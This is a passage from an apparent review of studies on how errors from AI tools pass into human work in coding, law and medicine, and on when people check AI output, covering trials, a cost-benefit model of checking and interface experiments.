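Finally, researchers usually leave out code that does not work, since a program that does nothing can't be meaningfully attacked. Egli and Balebako planned 3,900 samples, could run 3,832 and got correct output from 2,615, so they assessed the security of only 67% of the planned samples. Leaving out failed code is a bigger problem when AI changes which developers finish. Only 10 of the 22 developers without Copilot got the Gmail code to work, and they were probably the more capable ones, so comparing their code with that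 of the 20 who succeeded with Copilot would make Copilot look worse than it is. Mousavi and colleagues reduced this problem by including programs that needed only minor repairs.

### AI errors behind a null result

A study can find no significant difference in net effect even when many AI errors have propagated into the code. In the clearest example, *Lost at C*, severe flaws were no more frequent per line in the assisted students' code than in the other students' code, yet about 200 of the 564 flaws in the assisted students' code came from accepted suggestions.

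The Gemini experiment can't provide such a count, because Jost and colleagues had only the finished code and a survey. In the survey, one developer reported that Gemini's first version of the login code stored passwords as plain text. That developer knew about password storage and tested the code at each step. A developer without that knowledge might have submitted the first version, and another participant admitted to knowing too little about security to tell whether Gemini's code was insecure.

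A third developer changed how Gemini had inserted values into a database command, then discovered that Gemini's version had been correct.

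## Trials that score the whole product of AI-assisted work

Researchers can test for a security flaw, but a reader has to judge a legal memo or a treatment plan. In the trials below, researchers randomly assign who gets a working AI tool and leave its natural errors in place. In most of them, graders then mark the finished work without knowing who used the tool. The difference in marks between the groups measures the net effect of using it.

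It is hard to tell from an overall grade whether AI errors reached the final work. Suppose a law student's AI draft cites two cases that don't exist. She deletes one, misses the other and gets a B+ for a well-organised memo. A classmate working alone gets a B for a muddled memo with no false citations. The grades favour the AI. Researchers can count the false citation she missed only if the graders record it separately, and the one she deleted only if somebody keeps the draft.

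### Invented material in law students' work

*Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz, 2024) reports the first trial of this kind in law. Students worked much faster with GPT-4, but the quality of their analysis improved only slightly and inconsistently.

In *AI-Powered Lawyering* (2026), Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues tested two later tools, both since overtaken by newer ones. OpenAI's o1-preview was an early reasoning model, a type that works through a problem at length before answering. Vincent AI is a legal research product that retrieves legal sources and bases its answers on them. The 127 students from two American law schools each completed six assignments typical of a junior lawyer's work, such as a client email, a memo and a non-disclosure agreement. They did two with each tool and two without AI. The table gives the preprint's figures, as reported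 in LawNext's *Another new study of legal AI shows some models can significantly improve* (2025) and Law360's *Newer AI Chatbots May Improve Law Student Performance*.

| | No AI | Vincent AI | o1-preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pieces of invented material in the finished work | 4 | 3 | 11 |
| Gain in quality, on four of six assignments | – | 8% to 15% | 10% to 28% |
| Time saved, on five of six assignments | – | 14% to 37% | 12% to 28% |

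If every student finished every assignment, each column covers 254 pieces of work, with one invention for every 64 pieces without AI and one for every 23 with o1-preview. The counts are small enough that, if the true rates were equal, a split at least as uneven as 11 to 4 would still occur about 12% of the time. So o1-preview probably added inventions, but the trial doesn't firmly establish that it did.

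Students working without AI also invented things, so some of the 11 may be the students' own. The counts also leave out errors the students found and removed, so they don't measure what share of the AI's errors survived.

The quality gains came mainly from clearer, better organised and more professional writing, although o1-preview also deepened the legal analysis in three assignments. Accuracy improved with o1-preview when students had to analyse a single document supplied to them, but fell with Vincent AI on one assignment. A supervising lawyer who cares most about whether the sources are real might prefer Vincent AI, even though the graders saw larger gains with o1-preview. The trial is good evidence that these students produced better-rated work in less time, but much weaker evidence on whether their supervisors would have had fewer facts to correct.

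### Revising a good memo with AI

Bednar, Cleveland and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Human Legal Reasoning*, studied what happens once the AI is taken away. About 100 law students worked through four stages of one problem, on restrictions that stay attached to an object when it changes hands. Midwest Frontier AI's *Does AI Erode Legal Reasoning?* describes the stages. Students first had up to 75 minutes to write a memo on the law from five sources, and a randomly chosen half used Gemini 2.5 Pro. Then, without AI, everyone answered six questions from memory and spent up to an hour on a second memo, applying the law to a client's situation. Finally, everyone had 20 minutes to revise the second memo with Gemini.

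Students who used AI wrote first memos that were 50% to 70% better, according to Minnesota Law's *Research Insights*. Afterwards, they understood the law no less well than the control group and wrote better second memos. The researchers had predicted that their understanding would be worse.

Students could see their first memo while writing the second, so some of this advantage may come from having better notes. The advantage disappears once the researchers account for the quality of the first memo, which is consistent with either better notes or better understanding. Either way, the AI's contribution carried over into a document written without it. An error in the first memo could presumably carry over too, and anyone who checked only whether the second memo was written with AI would miss the error's source.

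In the last stage, weak memos tended to improve and strong ones got worse. Daniel Schwarcz, one of the researchers, offers an explanation in the American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?* that he calls speculation. He says the students were tired and short of time, and that AI revision can subtly make wording less precise, which authors easily overlook because they already know what they meant. For instance, if AI changed a student's correct statement that "a court may enforce the restriction" to "a court will enforce the restriction" and the student missed it, the error would pass into the memo.

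Regression to the mean is another explanation for at least part of the pattern. Grades depend partly on luck, and the highest-scoring memos have had more than their share of it. If graders marked the same memos again unchanged, the top scores would on average fall and the bottom ones rise. Measuring how much of the decline this accounts for would have required a group that revised without AI, but everyone used AI at this stage. The trial's randomised comparison therefore applies only to using AI early, and the finding on revision is more of a warning than a measured net effect.

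Schwarcz also points out that o1-preview and Vincent AI had helped strong students as well as weak ones in the earlier trial. If the decline is real, it may be due more to polishing finished work in a hurry than to the students' ability.

### Cardiologists with and without AMIE

In *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, O'Sullivan, Palepu and colleagues (2026) tested AMIE, Google's experimental medical system built on Gemini 2.0 Flash. They used the records of 107 real patients referred to a Stanford clinic for inherited heart disease. Two general cardiologists from a pool of nine assessed each patient. One, chosen at random, could read AMIE's assessment and question the system in a chat window. A specialist then judged the two cardiologists' assessments without knowing which cardiologist had access to AMIE.

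| Specialists' verdict | With AMIE | Without AMIE |
|---|---|---|
| Contains a clinically significant error | 14 of 107 (13.1%) | 26 of 107 (24.3%) |
| Leaves out important content | 19 of 107 (17.8%) | 40 of 107 (37.4%) |
| Better assessment overall (22 ties) | 50 of 107 (46.7%) | 35 of 107 (32.7%) |

The first two differences are statistically significant (p = 0.033 and p = 0.0021). Omissions fell even though editors of AI drafts often miss what a draft leaves out. This can happen when a draft, despite its gaps, covers more than a busy doctor would have alone.

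The cardiologists also reported a likely clinically significant hallucination by AMIE in 6.5% of cases, or seven patients. This is not AMIE's full error rate, because it includes only the hallucinations the cardiologists noticed. Those they missed are also the most likely to end up in the finished assessment. O'Sullivan and colleagues write that hallucinations are mostly identified when a cardiologist oversees the system, but they would need to know the total number of hallucinations to show that. The results also don't show how many of the 14 faulty assessments contain an error of AMIE's and how many contain only the cardiologist's own.

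The reported cases show how cardiologists found some of AMIE's errors. AMIE described excessive muscle ridges in one patient's heart that the imaging report didn't mention, and corrected itself when the cardiologist asked about them. In another case, AMIE had no access to the test dates and concluded that one of two conflicting measurements of heart function must be wrong. The cardiologist checked the chart and found that both were right, because the patient had been treated between the two tests.

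The trial supports the claim that cardiologists wrote better assessments of these patients with AMIE than without it. It can't show whether patients would do better, because nobody treated them on the basis of the assessments. The error question was also yes-or-no, so an assessment with one significant error counts the same as one with three.

### Trials that also track the AI's mistakes

Two other trials measured the net effect and separately examined the cases the AI got wrong. In the first, *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026), 66 law students reviewed debt cases in which the person sued had not responded. A court can then rule for the company that sued, but only if its paperwork meets certain requirements. For half the reviews, a system built on GPT-4.1 gave recommendations and quoted the relevant passages. Trained annotators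 had already checked every case three times to produce an answer key.

Accuracy rose by 5.3 percentage points, to about 94%, and reviewing took 26% less time. Students who saw a wrong recommendation usually rejected it, but they tended to get slightly fewer of these cases right than students who reviewed the same cases unaided. The gains from right recommendations were larger than this loss.

In the second trial, *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), 13 family doctors in Spain talked to simulated patients with deliberately difficult conditions. An AI system listened to every consultation and suggested diagnoses, but in some consultations the doctors couldn't see its suggestions. Doctors included the right diagnosis among their top three in 105 of 140 consultations (75%) when they could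 see the suggestions and in 78 of 120 (65%) when they couldn't.

The hidden suggestions also show how often doctors and the AI make the same mistake independently. When the AI's leading suggestion was wrong, the doctor's first diagnosis matched it in 29 of 51 consultations where the suggestion was visible and 19 of 47 where it was hidden. At the second rate, about 21 of the 29 matches would have happened anyway, so the suggestions may have caused roughly eight. The difference was not significant (p = 0.09), and the true number could be zero or about twice as high. Even so, counting all 29 as harm from the AI would probably greatly exaggerate the harm. One of the researchers works for the company that makes the system.

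### AI Consult in Kenyan clinics

Nobody's treatment or court case depended on the work in these trials. In contrast, Penda Health, which runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, has tested a tool called AI Consult in the care of its own patients. The tool is built on GPT-4o and comments on the notes clinicians type during a visit.

For *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), physicians reviewed 1,469 visits from 2024, when clinicians had to click a button to get the tool's advice. The reviewers judged the advice harmful in 115 visits, and the final notes fully or partly reflected it in 67 of those (58%). In 547 visits, the clinician's first notes already contained a risk, and the tool helped remove or reduce it in 118 of them (22%).

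Agweyu and colleagues conclude that clinicians were much more likely to act on harmful advice than on helpful advice. The comparison isn't quite fair. In a later audit of the 37 most serious cases, most involved omissions, such as the AI endorsing a wrong test or treatment the clinician had already written down. Such an error stays in the notes if the clinician does nothing, whereas helpful advice works only if the clinician changes something. The review also had no control group.

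Penda then rebuilt the tool to comment automatically, with a green, yellow or red signal. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), a study of about 40,000 visits, linked the tool to fewer diagnostic and treatment errors. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues then reported a randomised trial in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026), in which 103 clinicians treated 9,691 patients with or without the tool. Experts reviewed 2,000 of the visits. With AI, the odds of a better rating were about 70% higher for diagnoses, for treatment plans and for notes.

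Patients did not clearly benefit. Within 14 days, treatment had failed for 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI group (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 in the control group (2.0%). After adjustment for differences between clinicians and clinics, the estimate favoured the AI group, with a plausible range from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more. The researchers had designed the trial to detect a halving of failures, so they could easily have missed a smaller benefit.

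The experts also reviewed 1,000 of the tool's red alerts and judged 42 to be unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. They thought the clinician's response was unjustified in 716 cases. They rated 918 alerts as safe or mostly safe, so at least 634 of the unjustified responses were to sound advice. Clinicians in these clinics seem to have ignored good advice far more often than they followed bad advice.

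### What a better average can hide

These results make a reasonable case for using AI even though some of its errors survive, because work done without it also contains errors, which a ban would leave in place. Law students working without AI invented material, and nearly a quarter of the unaided cardiology assessments contained a significant error. Worledge and colleagues audited 188 debt cases that a Los Angeles court had already decided by default, and found that 4% had defects that should have ruled out the judgment. The court's attorneys have about four minutes per case.

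One objection is that the average depends on which tasks the researchers choose. The best-known demonstration is *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, a 2023 experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues with 758 consultants at the Boston Consulting Group. On a set of tasks that suited GPT-4, consultants who had it worked faster and produced better work. For a separate task, the researchers designed a business case to mislead the model, putting the decisive clues in interview notes rather than in the spreadsheet. About 85% of consultants without AI reached the right answer, compared with 60% to 70% of those with it. Current models might well solve that case, but they will have other weaknesses, and a consultant may not know which tasks will expose them.

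Averages also mix errors of very different severity. In the debt cases, the accuracy gain came mostly from fewer false alarms. Of the 11 reviews where a defect should have ruled out judgment, unaided students caught eight and students with AI caught nine. A difference of one case is almost no evidence of whether the tool helps with the errors that matter most to the person being sued. There was stronger evidence that it helps with another serious problem, inconsistencies such as a company requesting more money than it had originally claimed. Unaided students caught 11 of 18 and students with AI caught 17.

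With AMIE, 11.2 fewer assessments per 100 contained a significant error. Suppose this net figure hides one new and unusually dangerous error per 100 assessments. AMIE would then have prevented 12.2 ordinary errors and added one dangerous one, which would have to do more than 12 times as much harm as an ordinary error to cancel the benefit. So large a difference in harm is unlikely in most paperwork, but it is plausible in cardiology, where one mistake can delay treatment and another can kill.

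AI can also introduce new kinds of errors, which existing checks may miss because they were developed to catch human mistakes. Judges expect lawyers to misread cases, but until recently had little reason to suspect that a cited case didn't exist, as has now happened in real filings. A widely used model can also repeat one error across thousands of offices, while people working alone tend to make different ones. When Chen and colleagues gave cancer specialists the same AI drafts, the specialists' replies became more alike. A trial that averages over separate cases won't measure the damage from many people making the same mistake at once.

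Rare errors are hard to rule out in a trial of any affordable size. If an event never occurs in *n* independent cases, its true rate could still plausibly be as high as about 3/*n*. For the 107 assessments written with AMIE, that limit is 2.8%. In the Kenyan trial of 4,693 patients, reviewers attributed none of the deaths or hospitalisations to the AI, so the limit is about 0.06%. Rare benefits, such as catching an emergency that the clinician would have missed, are just as hard to detect. Simulations run after the trial suggested that detecting a modest difference in such events, in either direction, would take more than 100,000 patients.

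## Expertise, time pressure and the cost of checking

Missing an error can cost far more time than a check would have taken, but most checks find nothing. A simple model shows when checking pays. Suppose clinic staff review letters drafted by an AI system. Let *p* be the chance that a draft contains an error, *d* the chance that a check finds it, *L* the loss if the error stays in, and *c* the cost of the check. Checking saves more than it costs when:

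*p × d × L > c*

Suppose a check takes 3 minutes and finds 80% of errors, and staff spend an hour on phone calls and rebooking for each error that goes out. The table applies these figures to three AI systems, assuming at most one error per letter.

| Drafts with an error | 10% | 6% | 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time a check saves | 4.8 min | 2.9 min | 1.0 min |
| Does a 3-minute check pay? | Yes | No | No |
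| Letters sent with an error | 2% | 6% | 2% |
| Average time spent per letter on checks and errors | 4.2 min | 3.6 min | 1.2 min |

With the system that makes an error in 10% of drafts, staff check every letter and miss one error in five, so 2% of letters go out with an error. With the system that makes an error in 2% of drafts, checking is no longer worth the time, so staff stop, and 2% of letters still go out with an error. The second system makes one-fifth as many errors, but the clinic only saves time and patients get letters that are no better. Checking stops being worth the time once fewer than 6.25% of drafts contain an error, so patients are worse off with a 6% error rate than with a 10% one, because staff don't check and 6% of letters go out with an error.

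These results depend on whose losses are counted. Staff may consider only the hour they would lose themselves, while a patient who misses an appointment may lose much more. If the full loss were equivalent to 600 minutes, checking would be worthwhile even at 2%, because it would save an average of 9.6 minutes (0.02 × 0.8 × 600), but staff who counted only their own 60 minutes would still skip it.

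Staff can also check only some of the drafts. Suppose they could identify a risky tenth with an error rate of 11%, while the rest had a rate of 1%. The average would still be 2%, but checking only the risky tenth would be worthwhile and would cut the share of letters sent with an error to about 1.1%. This works only if risky drafts look different from safe ones, and fluent text often makes them look alike.

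The figures are invented. The experiments below test parts of the formula, but none shows that people stop checking at such a threshold as a system improves.

### Explanations that make checking cheaper

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) used mazes to test a similar account of checking. Participants had to decide which of four exits a maze led to. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was wrong for one maze in five. Some participants also saw the AI's route highlighted on the maze, and whenever the AI was wrong, that route went through a wall.

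In the first experiment, with 340 people, the highlighted route made participants less likely to accept wrong suggestions in the largest mazes (50 by 50 squares). It made no measurable difference in the two smaller sizes, although the researchers had expected it to help in the middle one. Checking a route means looking along a coloured line for a crossed wall, which is much quicker than solving a large maze but takes only slightly less effort than solving a small one.

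Explanations that gave the AI's route in words ("left, left, up") were harder to use, and participants accepted wrong suggestions about as often as with no explanation. In a small follow-up, the route changed colour after crossing a wall, and none of the 15 participants who saw this accepted a wrong suggestion. The colour change left participants little to check, so *c* fell almost to zero and *d* rose.

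Vasconcelos and colleagues also tested the effect of higher stakes in an experiment with 114 people. Participants accepted fewer wrong suggestions when each correct answer earned them 50 cents than when it earned one cent. The higher reward corresponds to a larger *L* in the formula.

Checking was unusually easy in the mazes because every wrong answer came with a visible illegal move. A language model, by contrast, can give the wrong appointment date with a plausible reason for it. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, a 2026 review by Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, similarly distinguishes between chatbots citing sources and giving explanations. Citing sources makes an answer easier to check and tends to reduce reliance on wrong answers, whereas explanations alone can increase reliance on right and wrong answers alike.

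### When rejecting a suggestion means more work

Finding an error usually means spending more time to fix it. If a repair takes time *k*, checking is worthwhile only when *p × d × (L − k) > c*. In the clinic example with a 10% error rate, checking would stop being worthwhile if each repair took more than 22.5 minutes.

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, tested a task in which correcting an error took much less work. They showed 2,784 online workers ten tables from company reports, each with a greenhouse gas emissions figure supposedly produced by an AI. The workers had to decide whether each figure was right, and half of them also had to enter the correct value whenever they rejected one.

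Workers who had to enter a value rejected fewer figures and missed more of the wrong ones. All workers needed the table to judge a figure, so the requirement added work mainly after the check. Those who had to enter a value may have looked less carefully, or they may have noticed errors and let them pass to avoid the typing. The second behavior is well known in survey research, where people often answer "no" once they learn that a "yes" brings more questions. The experiment can't separate the two explanations.

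Requiring workers to enter a value did not lower their overall accuracy. These workers also rejected fewer correct figures. They were right 68% of the time, compared with 66% for the others, and accuracy was about the same after adjustment for other differences. The extra work seems to have made people reluctant to reject any figure, right or wrong. This reluctance could still do harm in a clinic, where missing a wrong dose is usually worse than querying a correct one.

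Money had no consistent effect in the emissions task, unlike in the maze experiment. Beck and colleagues offered £0.75 to the most accurate tenth of workers, so an average worker could expect to gain less than 8 pence from the whole task. The maze solvers could earn 50 cents for each answer and knew every correct one would count. The emissions task may also have been too hard for extra effort to help much.

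Workers caught far fewer errors when the errors were harder to recognise. They caught 82% of figures with mistakes such as swapped digits, about 77% of figures from the wrong year or the wrong category of emissions, and only 31% of errors that required an understanding of the reporting rules to recognise. *d* therefore varies too much between types of error for a single value to represent them all. If *d* is 0.31 instead of 0.8 in the clinic example, checking is no longer worthwhile when fewer than about 16% of drafts contain an error.

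### Time pressure

Checking takes time that staff could spend on other work. If the clinic's staff are so busy that each minute counts double, *c* rises from 3 to 6, and checking is worthwhile only when more than 12.5% of drafts contain an error. They would then stop checking drafts from even the worst of the three systems, and 10% of its letters would go out with an error.

*Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2023) measured the effect of time pressure with logic puzzles in which participants prescribed medicines to imaginary aliens. Some of the 316 people in the main experiment saw a timer with a recommended limit of 60 seconds per puzzle. A simulated AI suggested the best medicine 60% of the time, an acceptable but inferior one 20% and a wrong one 20%. The best medicine scored a full point and the acceptable one half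 a point.

| | Followed flawed advice | Average score | Seconds per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, no timer | – | 66% | 86 |
| No AI, timer | – | 51% | 44 |
| Advice shown at once, no timer | 41% | 77% | 76 |
| Advice shown at once, timer | 59% | 74% | 41 |
| Advice shown after a first answer, no timer | 36% | 79% | 79 |
| Advice shown after a first answer, timer | 44% | 76% | 55 |

When the advice appeared immediately, the timer raised the share of flawed advice that people followed from 41% to 59%. The increase was smaller when people had to answer before seeing the advice. Flawed advice included recommendations of the inferior medicines, so some of these answers still earned half a point.

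The timer lowered the average score by 15 percentage points among people without AI, but by only 3 among those who had its advice. Following the AI more often under pressure may therefore have been sensible on the whole, even though it meant accepting more of its errors. It would be less sensible with a worse AI, or in work where one serious error outweighs many small gains.

In an earlier experiment, Swaroop and colleagues had 159 people alternate between five-minute blocks with and without the timer. People followed 51% of the flawed advice without the timer and 56% with it, a difference that could easily be chance. But people who had worked under the timer kept working fast after it disappeared, so the blocks without it were a poor measure of unhurried work.

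*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) found a subtler effect in pathology. In the study, 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with estimates from a real AI system. Half of the images came with a ten-second countdown.

To count wrong decisions, the researchers used a threshold of 25% tumour cells, the minimum for one type of DNA test. In 38 of 560 assisted estimates, or about 7%, an expert moved from the correct side of the threshold to the wrong side, where the AI's estimate was. The count was 19 out of 280 both with and without the countdown. In another 29 cases, the AI was right and an expert moved from the wrong side to the correct one.

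The 7% is a share of all assisted estimates, including those where the AI was right, so it doesn't show how often experts gave in when the AI was wrong. As with the radiologists who reread brain-scan findings, some of these changes might have happened without the AI.

The overturned estimates were off by an average of 27.8 percentage points under the countdown, compared with 19.4 without it. Rosbach and colleagues conclude that time pressure makes such errors more severe. But each condition had only 19 cases, and the errors varied widely in both, so a gap of this size could easily arise by chance.

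There is firmer evidence that the experts relied more on the AI when hurried. The researchers scored each answer from 0 (the expert kept the first estimate) to 1 (the expert adopted the AI's). An expert who moved from 20% to 30% after seeing the AI's 40% would score 0.5. The average score rose from 0.48 without the countdown to 0.54 with it. As with the alien puzzles, the AI helped on the whole, reducing the experts' average error from 13.6 percentage points to 11.7 without the countdown and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it.

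A countdown may not reproduce the time pressure of a busy laboratory well. In an earlier paper on the same experiment, *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*, Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues (2024) point out that real pressure comes from the number of specimens waiting. A pathologist with a full tray can still spend five minutes on a difficult slide and hurry through the easy ones.

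### Knowing the subject and knowing AI

Knowledge of the subject should make checks faster and more effective. A pharmacist sees at once that a dose is too high, while a receptionist has to look it up and may misread the table. Familiarity with AI should also help people judge how likely an error is and where to look for one, even in a subject they know little about.

*AI Knows Best?* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared 47 trained tutors with 48 online crowdworkers. Participants judged whether a tutor had praised a student effectively, for example by mentioning the student's effort instead of just saying "good job". They did 20 tasks without AI and 20 with verdicts from GPT-4, four of which were wrong. In further sets of tasks, the AI also explained its verdicts.

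| | Tutors | Crowdworkers |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers where the AI was wrong, working alone | 52% | 54% |
| Wrong answers where the AI was wrong, seeing its verdict | 66% | 76% |
| Wrong answers where the AI was right, working alone | 25% | 22% |
| Wrong answers where the AI was right, seeing its verdict | 21% | 13% |
| Overall accuracy, working alone | 70% | 71% |
| Overall accuracy, seeing the AI's verdict | 70% | 74% |

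The tutors and crowdworkers often agreed with the AI's wrong verdicts, but they would have got about half of these cases wrong anyway. Seeing the wrong verdict raised the tutors' error rate by 14 percentage points and the crowdworkers' by 22. The tutors also gained less from right verdicts. They resisted the AI more overall, but were not clearly better at spotting its mistakes. Everyone would have done better by accepting all the AI's verdicts, which were right 80% of the time.

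Without AI, the tutors were no more accurate than the crowdworkers, so the experiment is a weak test of real expertise. The tutors were also younger, with an average age of 22 compared with 39. Experts seem to do better when they do know more. Very experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions better than beginners, specialists corrected more errors in translated abstracts than translators did, and experienced developers wrote safer code.

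Pathology experts with more years of experience moved less towards the AI's estimates. The difference between those with under five years and those with over 15 was about 0.18 on the scale from 0 to 1, though only two of the 28 experts had under five years. As with the tutors, relying less on the AI does not necessarily mean relying on it at the right times.

When GPT-4 gave written reasons for its verdicts on praise, participants took longer and agreed with it more, whether it was right or wrong. The reasons apparently did little to help them find mistakes. The highlighted maze routes had the opposite effect, probably because people could check them.

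The most direct evidence on familiarity with AI comes from *The Decision to Verify* by Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), who gave 199 people six factual questions along with a chatbot's answer to each. Three of the answers were wrong, and participants could look things up online. Those who knew more about chatbots were more accurate when the chatbot was wrong. Expertise in any one subject is unlikely to explain this, because the questions ranged from forests to investment funds.

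Being familiar with AI is also different from being sceptical of it. In the emissions task, people with a less favourable view of AI caught more errors and were more accurate overall, although they also rejected more correct figures. But more than half of the figures that counted towards their score were wrong, so suspicion helped. With an AI that is right 98% of the time, the same suspicion would mostly produce false alarms. The Pakistan trial with planted errors showed that training in how to evaluate AI output doesn't guarantee protection against its errors either.

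### Learning from the AI's mistakes

In the model, staff know how often the AI is wrong, whereas real users have to estimate this from the errors they notice. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) studied how seeing errors changes people's willingness to use a tool. They showed 577 Americans ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram, of which one, three or five failed. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves, with a reward of 50 cents if it produced the right diagram.

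| Failures seen | Average bid | Bid if the tool kept failing at the same rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $0.27 | $0.45 |
| 30% | $0.24 | $0.35 |
| 50% | $0.21 | $0.25 |

The last column shows the bids of a hypothetical person who expected the tool to keep failing at the rate they had seen and cared only about the average payoff. Those bids fall by 20 cents between the first row and the last, while participants' actual bids fell by 6 cents. Participants had to write their own instructions for the tool, which gave them a reason to bid less overall. Even so, they seem to have adjusted their expectations less than the failures warranted.

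Whether the tool had failed on simple or complicated diagrams also made no significant difference. Anthis and colleagues had expected failures on simple diagrams to put people off the tool more, because such failures are more surprising.

The bids measure willingness to use the tool and don't directly measure checking. Someone who expects a tool to fail half the time may refuse to use it, or may use it and check everything. If people's estimates of *p* do move slowly, though, staff might keep checking for a while after a system improves and be slow to resume after it gets worse.

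Beck and colleagues came closer to testing this. Half of their workers started with three correct emissions figures, and the other half started with three wrong ones. This made no meaningful difference to how many errors the workers caught in the next seven tables. However, nobody told the workers which of the first three figures were wrong, so those who missed the errors could not learn from them.

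Research on visual search suggests another way a better AI could lead to worse checking. People looking for targets such as weapons in X-ray images of luggage miss a larger share of them when the targets are rare. If the same is true of AI errors, *d* falls along with *p*. Suppose staff check every letter from the 2% system, but find only 60% of the errors instead of 80%. Then 0.8% of letters go out with an error instead of 0.4%. The parallel is imperfect, because people in visual search experiments have to search every image, while staff can decide not to check a letter.

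None of these experiments properly tested the model, which would require giving different groups systems with different error rates, letting the groups work for weeks, and recording how often they checked and what they found.

### What people say about checking

*Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026) reports a May 2025 survey of 1,503 Americans by researchers from Google and the Ad Council Research Institute. Seventy percent of respondents said that generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes. Those who called themselves very familiar with the technology had 2.6 times the odds of saying that it often makes mistakes, compared with those who weren't familiar with it.

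The researchers also asked an open question about whether, why and how people check the results. Of the 890 who gave a usable answer, 75% said they checked at least sometimes, including 13% who said they always did. These percentages do not cover all 1,503 respondents, because many did not use generative AI or gave no usable answer.

Many of the reasons people gave correspond to terms in the model. Some checked because they had caught the AI inventing references, which suggests a high *p*. Others checked when the topic mattered, when the result would go to a client, or when a mistake would embarrass them, so *L* was high. Among those who didn't check, some used AI only for entertainment or had come to trust it. Others said checking was too much work and defeated the purpose of using AI to save time.

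About a quarter of the 890 respondents said they compared results with other sources, usually with a search engine or on websites. Some followed the links in the AI's answer, and a few asked another AI tool or a human expert. Some only read through the answer for anything that seemed wrong. Eleven percent said they checked when a result looked suspicious or contradicted what they knew, so they would tend to miss errors that look normal.

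These survey answers don't show how much checking people do. Someone who checks one AI answer in 20 can truthfully say "sometimes", and people may overstate a habit they think they should have. Suppose the 75% check one AI answer in five, and each check finds 80% of the errors. If everyone uses AI equally often, checking then removes 0.75 × 0.2 × 0.8, or 12%, of the errors. The same survey result would fit a much higher or lower figure.

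Blanchard and colleagues found a similar gap in the experimental literature. Nearly all the studies they reviewed measured whether people relied on the AI, but few directly measured whether people doubted its answers or checked them. They treat doubt, checking and reliance as separate, and distinguish trying to check an answer from succeeding.

Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne recorded checks directly, using a browser extension that logged the pages participants visited. Whether people checked depended more on their existing attitudes, such as their trust in chatbots, than on the answer in front of them. Some checked regardless of the question, while others accepted the chatbot's answers by default. Similarly, Swaroop and colleagues found that people who followed flawed advice more often in the first half of the session also tended to do so in the second. This consistency fits poorly with the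 idea that people weigh up each item separately.

Participants who looked things up with another AI tool tended to give more accurate answers, but those who used ordinary web search did not. This may be only because more capable participants preferred AI tools.

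## Interface changes meant to stop errors

If people check AI output largely out of habit, redesigning the screen may work better than asking them to be careful. Designers have tried to intervene at each step an error has to pass. Some displays point the reader to doubtful passages, and others ask her a question before she can accept the output. Others put evidence beside the output so she can check it faster, or add an automated reviewer.

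To judge such a change, one also has to know how much correct output people reject and how much time they spend.

### Marking doubtful passages

A language model assigns a probability to each word it writes, and software can shade the words with the lowest probabilities. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) compared this shading with two coarser displays. The 192 participants, all Americans with university degrees and no medical job, answered eight difficult medical questions with help from GPT-4o-mini, which was wrong on four of them. Participants could also follow links or search the web.

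| Uncertainty shown | Agreed with the AI | Final answers correct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.4% | 65.7% |
| One score for the whole answer | 65.7% | 61.7% |
| A score for each argument, in a diagram | 66.9% | 64.6% |
| Shading on each word | 73.0% | 64.8% |

Shaded words made people agree with the AI more often, and the increase did not differ measurably between right and wrong answers. Because half the answers were wrong, such an increase can't improve accuracy. None of the differences in the last column is significant. The same display might have looked successful with a model that was right 90% of the time.

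Shading a model's low-probability words can mislead readers, because a word's probability reflects the choice of word more than the truth of the claim. A model may split its probability between "doctor" and "physician" and then assign a high probability to the wrong drug name. Readers may also take the unshaded words as confirmed.

Instead, people who saw the diagram checked less, clicking about 43% fewer links than the control group and making 28% fewer web searches. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the diagram let them judge the answer's reliability without looking elsewhere. But they were not measurably more accurate, and they did not finish measurably faster. The lost checks may not have helped much in this task. One participant who reported careful web searches and great confidence got only half the questions right.

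Highlights are more useful when they fall on actual errors. Those that Sarti and colleagues gave translators led them to edit more of the planted errors, although some translators also changed far more text overall. A behavioural nudge like the warning display in the follow-up to the Pakistan trial could have a similar drawback, because a doctor who doubts all advice also loses the benefit of good advice.

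### Questions before acceptance

A *cognitive forcing function* is a step that makes people reason about something before they can continue. Checklists in medicine and aviation work this way. Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec (2026), in *Think Before You Accept*, tried one in a data science course at an American university. Students drafted a short research proposal and received eight suggestions for improving it from GPT-4.1. The researchers deliberately made four of them bad. One cited an invented or misapplied theory with fictitious references, and another recommended an irrelevant source of data.

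The 129 students in the main comparison accepted or rejected each suggestion separately, and about half of them also had to write a brief reason for every decision. Those who gave reasons accepted 41% of the flawed suggestions, compared with 65% for the others. They accepted 86% of the sound suggestions, compared with 81%, a difference that could be due to chance. The model then built the accepted suggestions into a revised proposal, so students who gave reasons approved an average of about 1.6 flawed changes to their text, and the others about 2.6. Everyone had seen a general warning that AI content can include mistakes, but many still accepted flawed suggestions.

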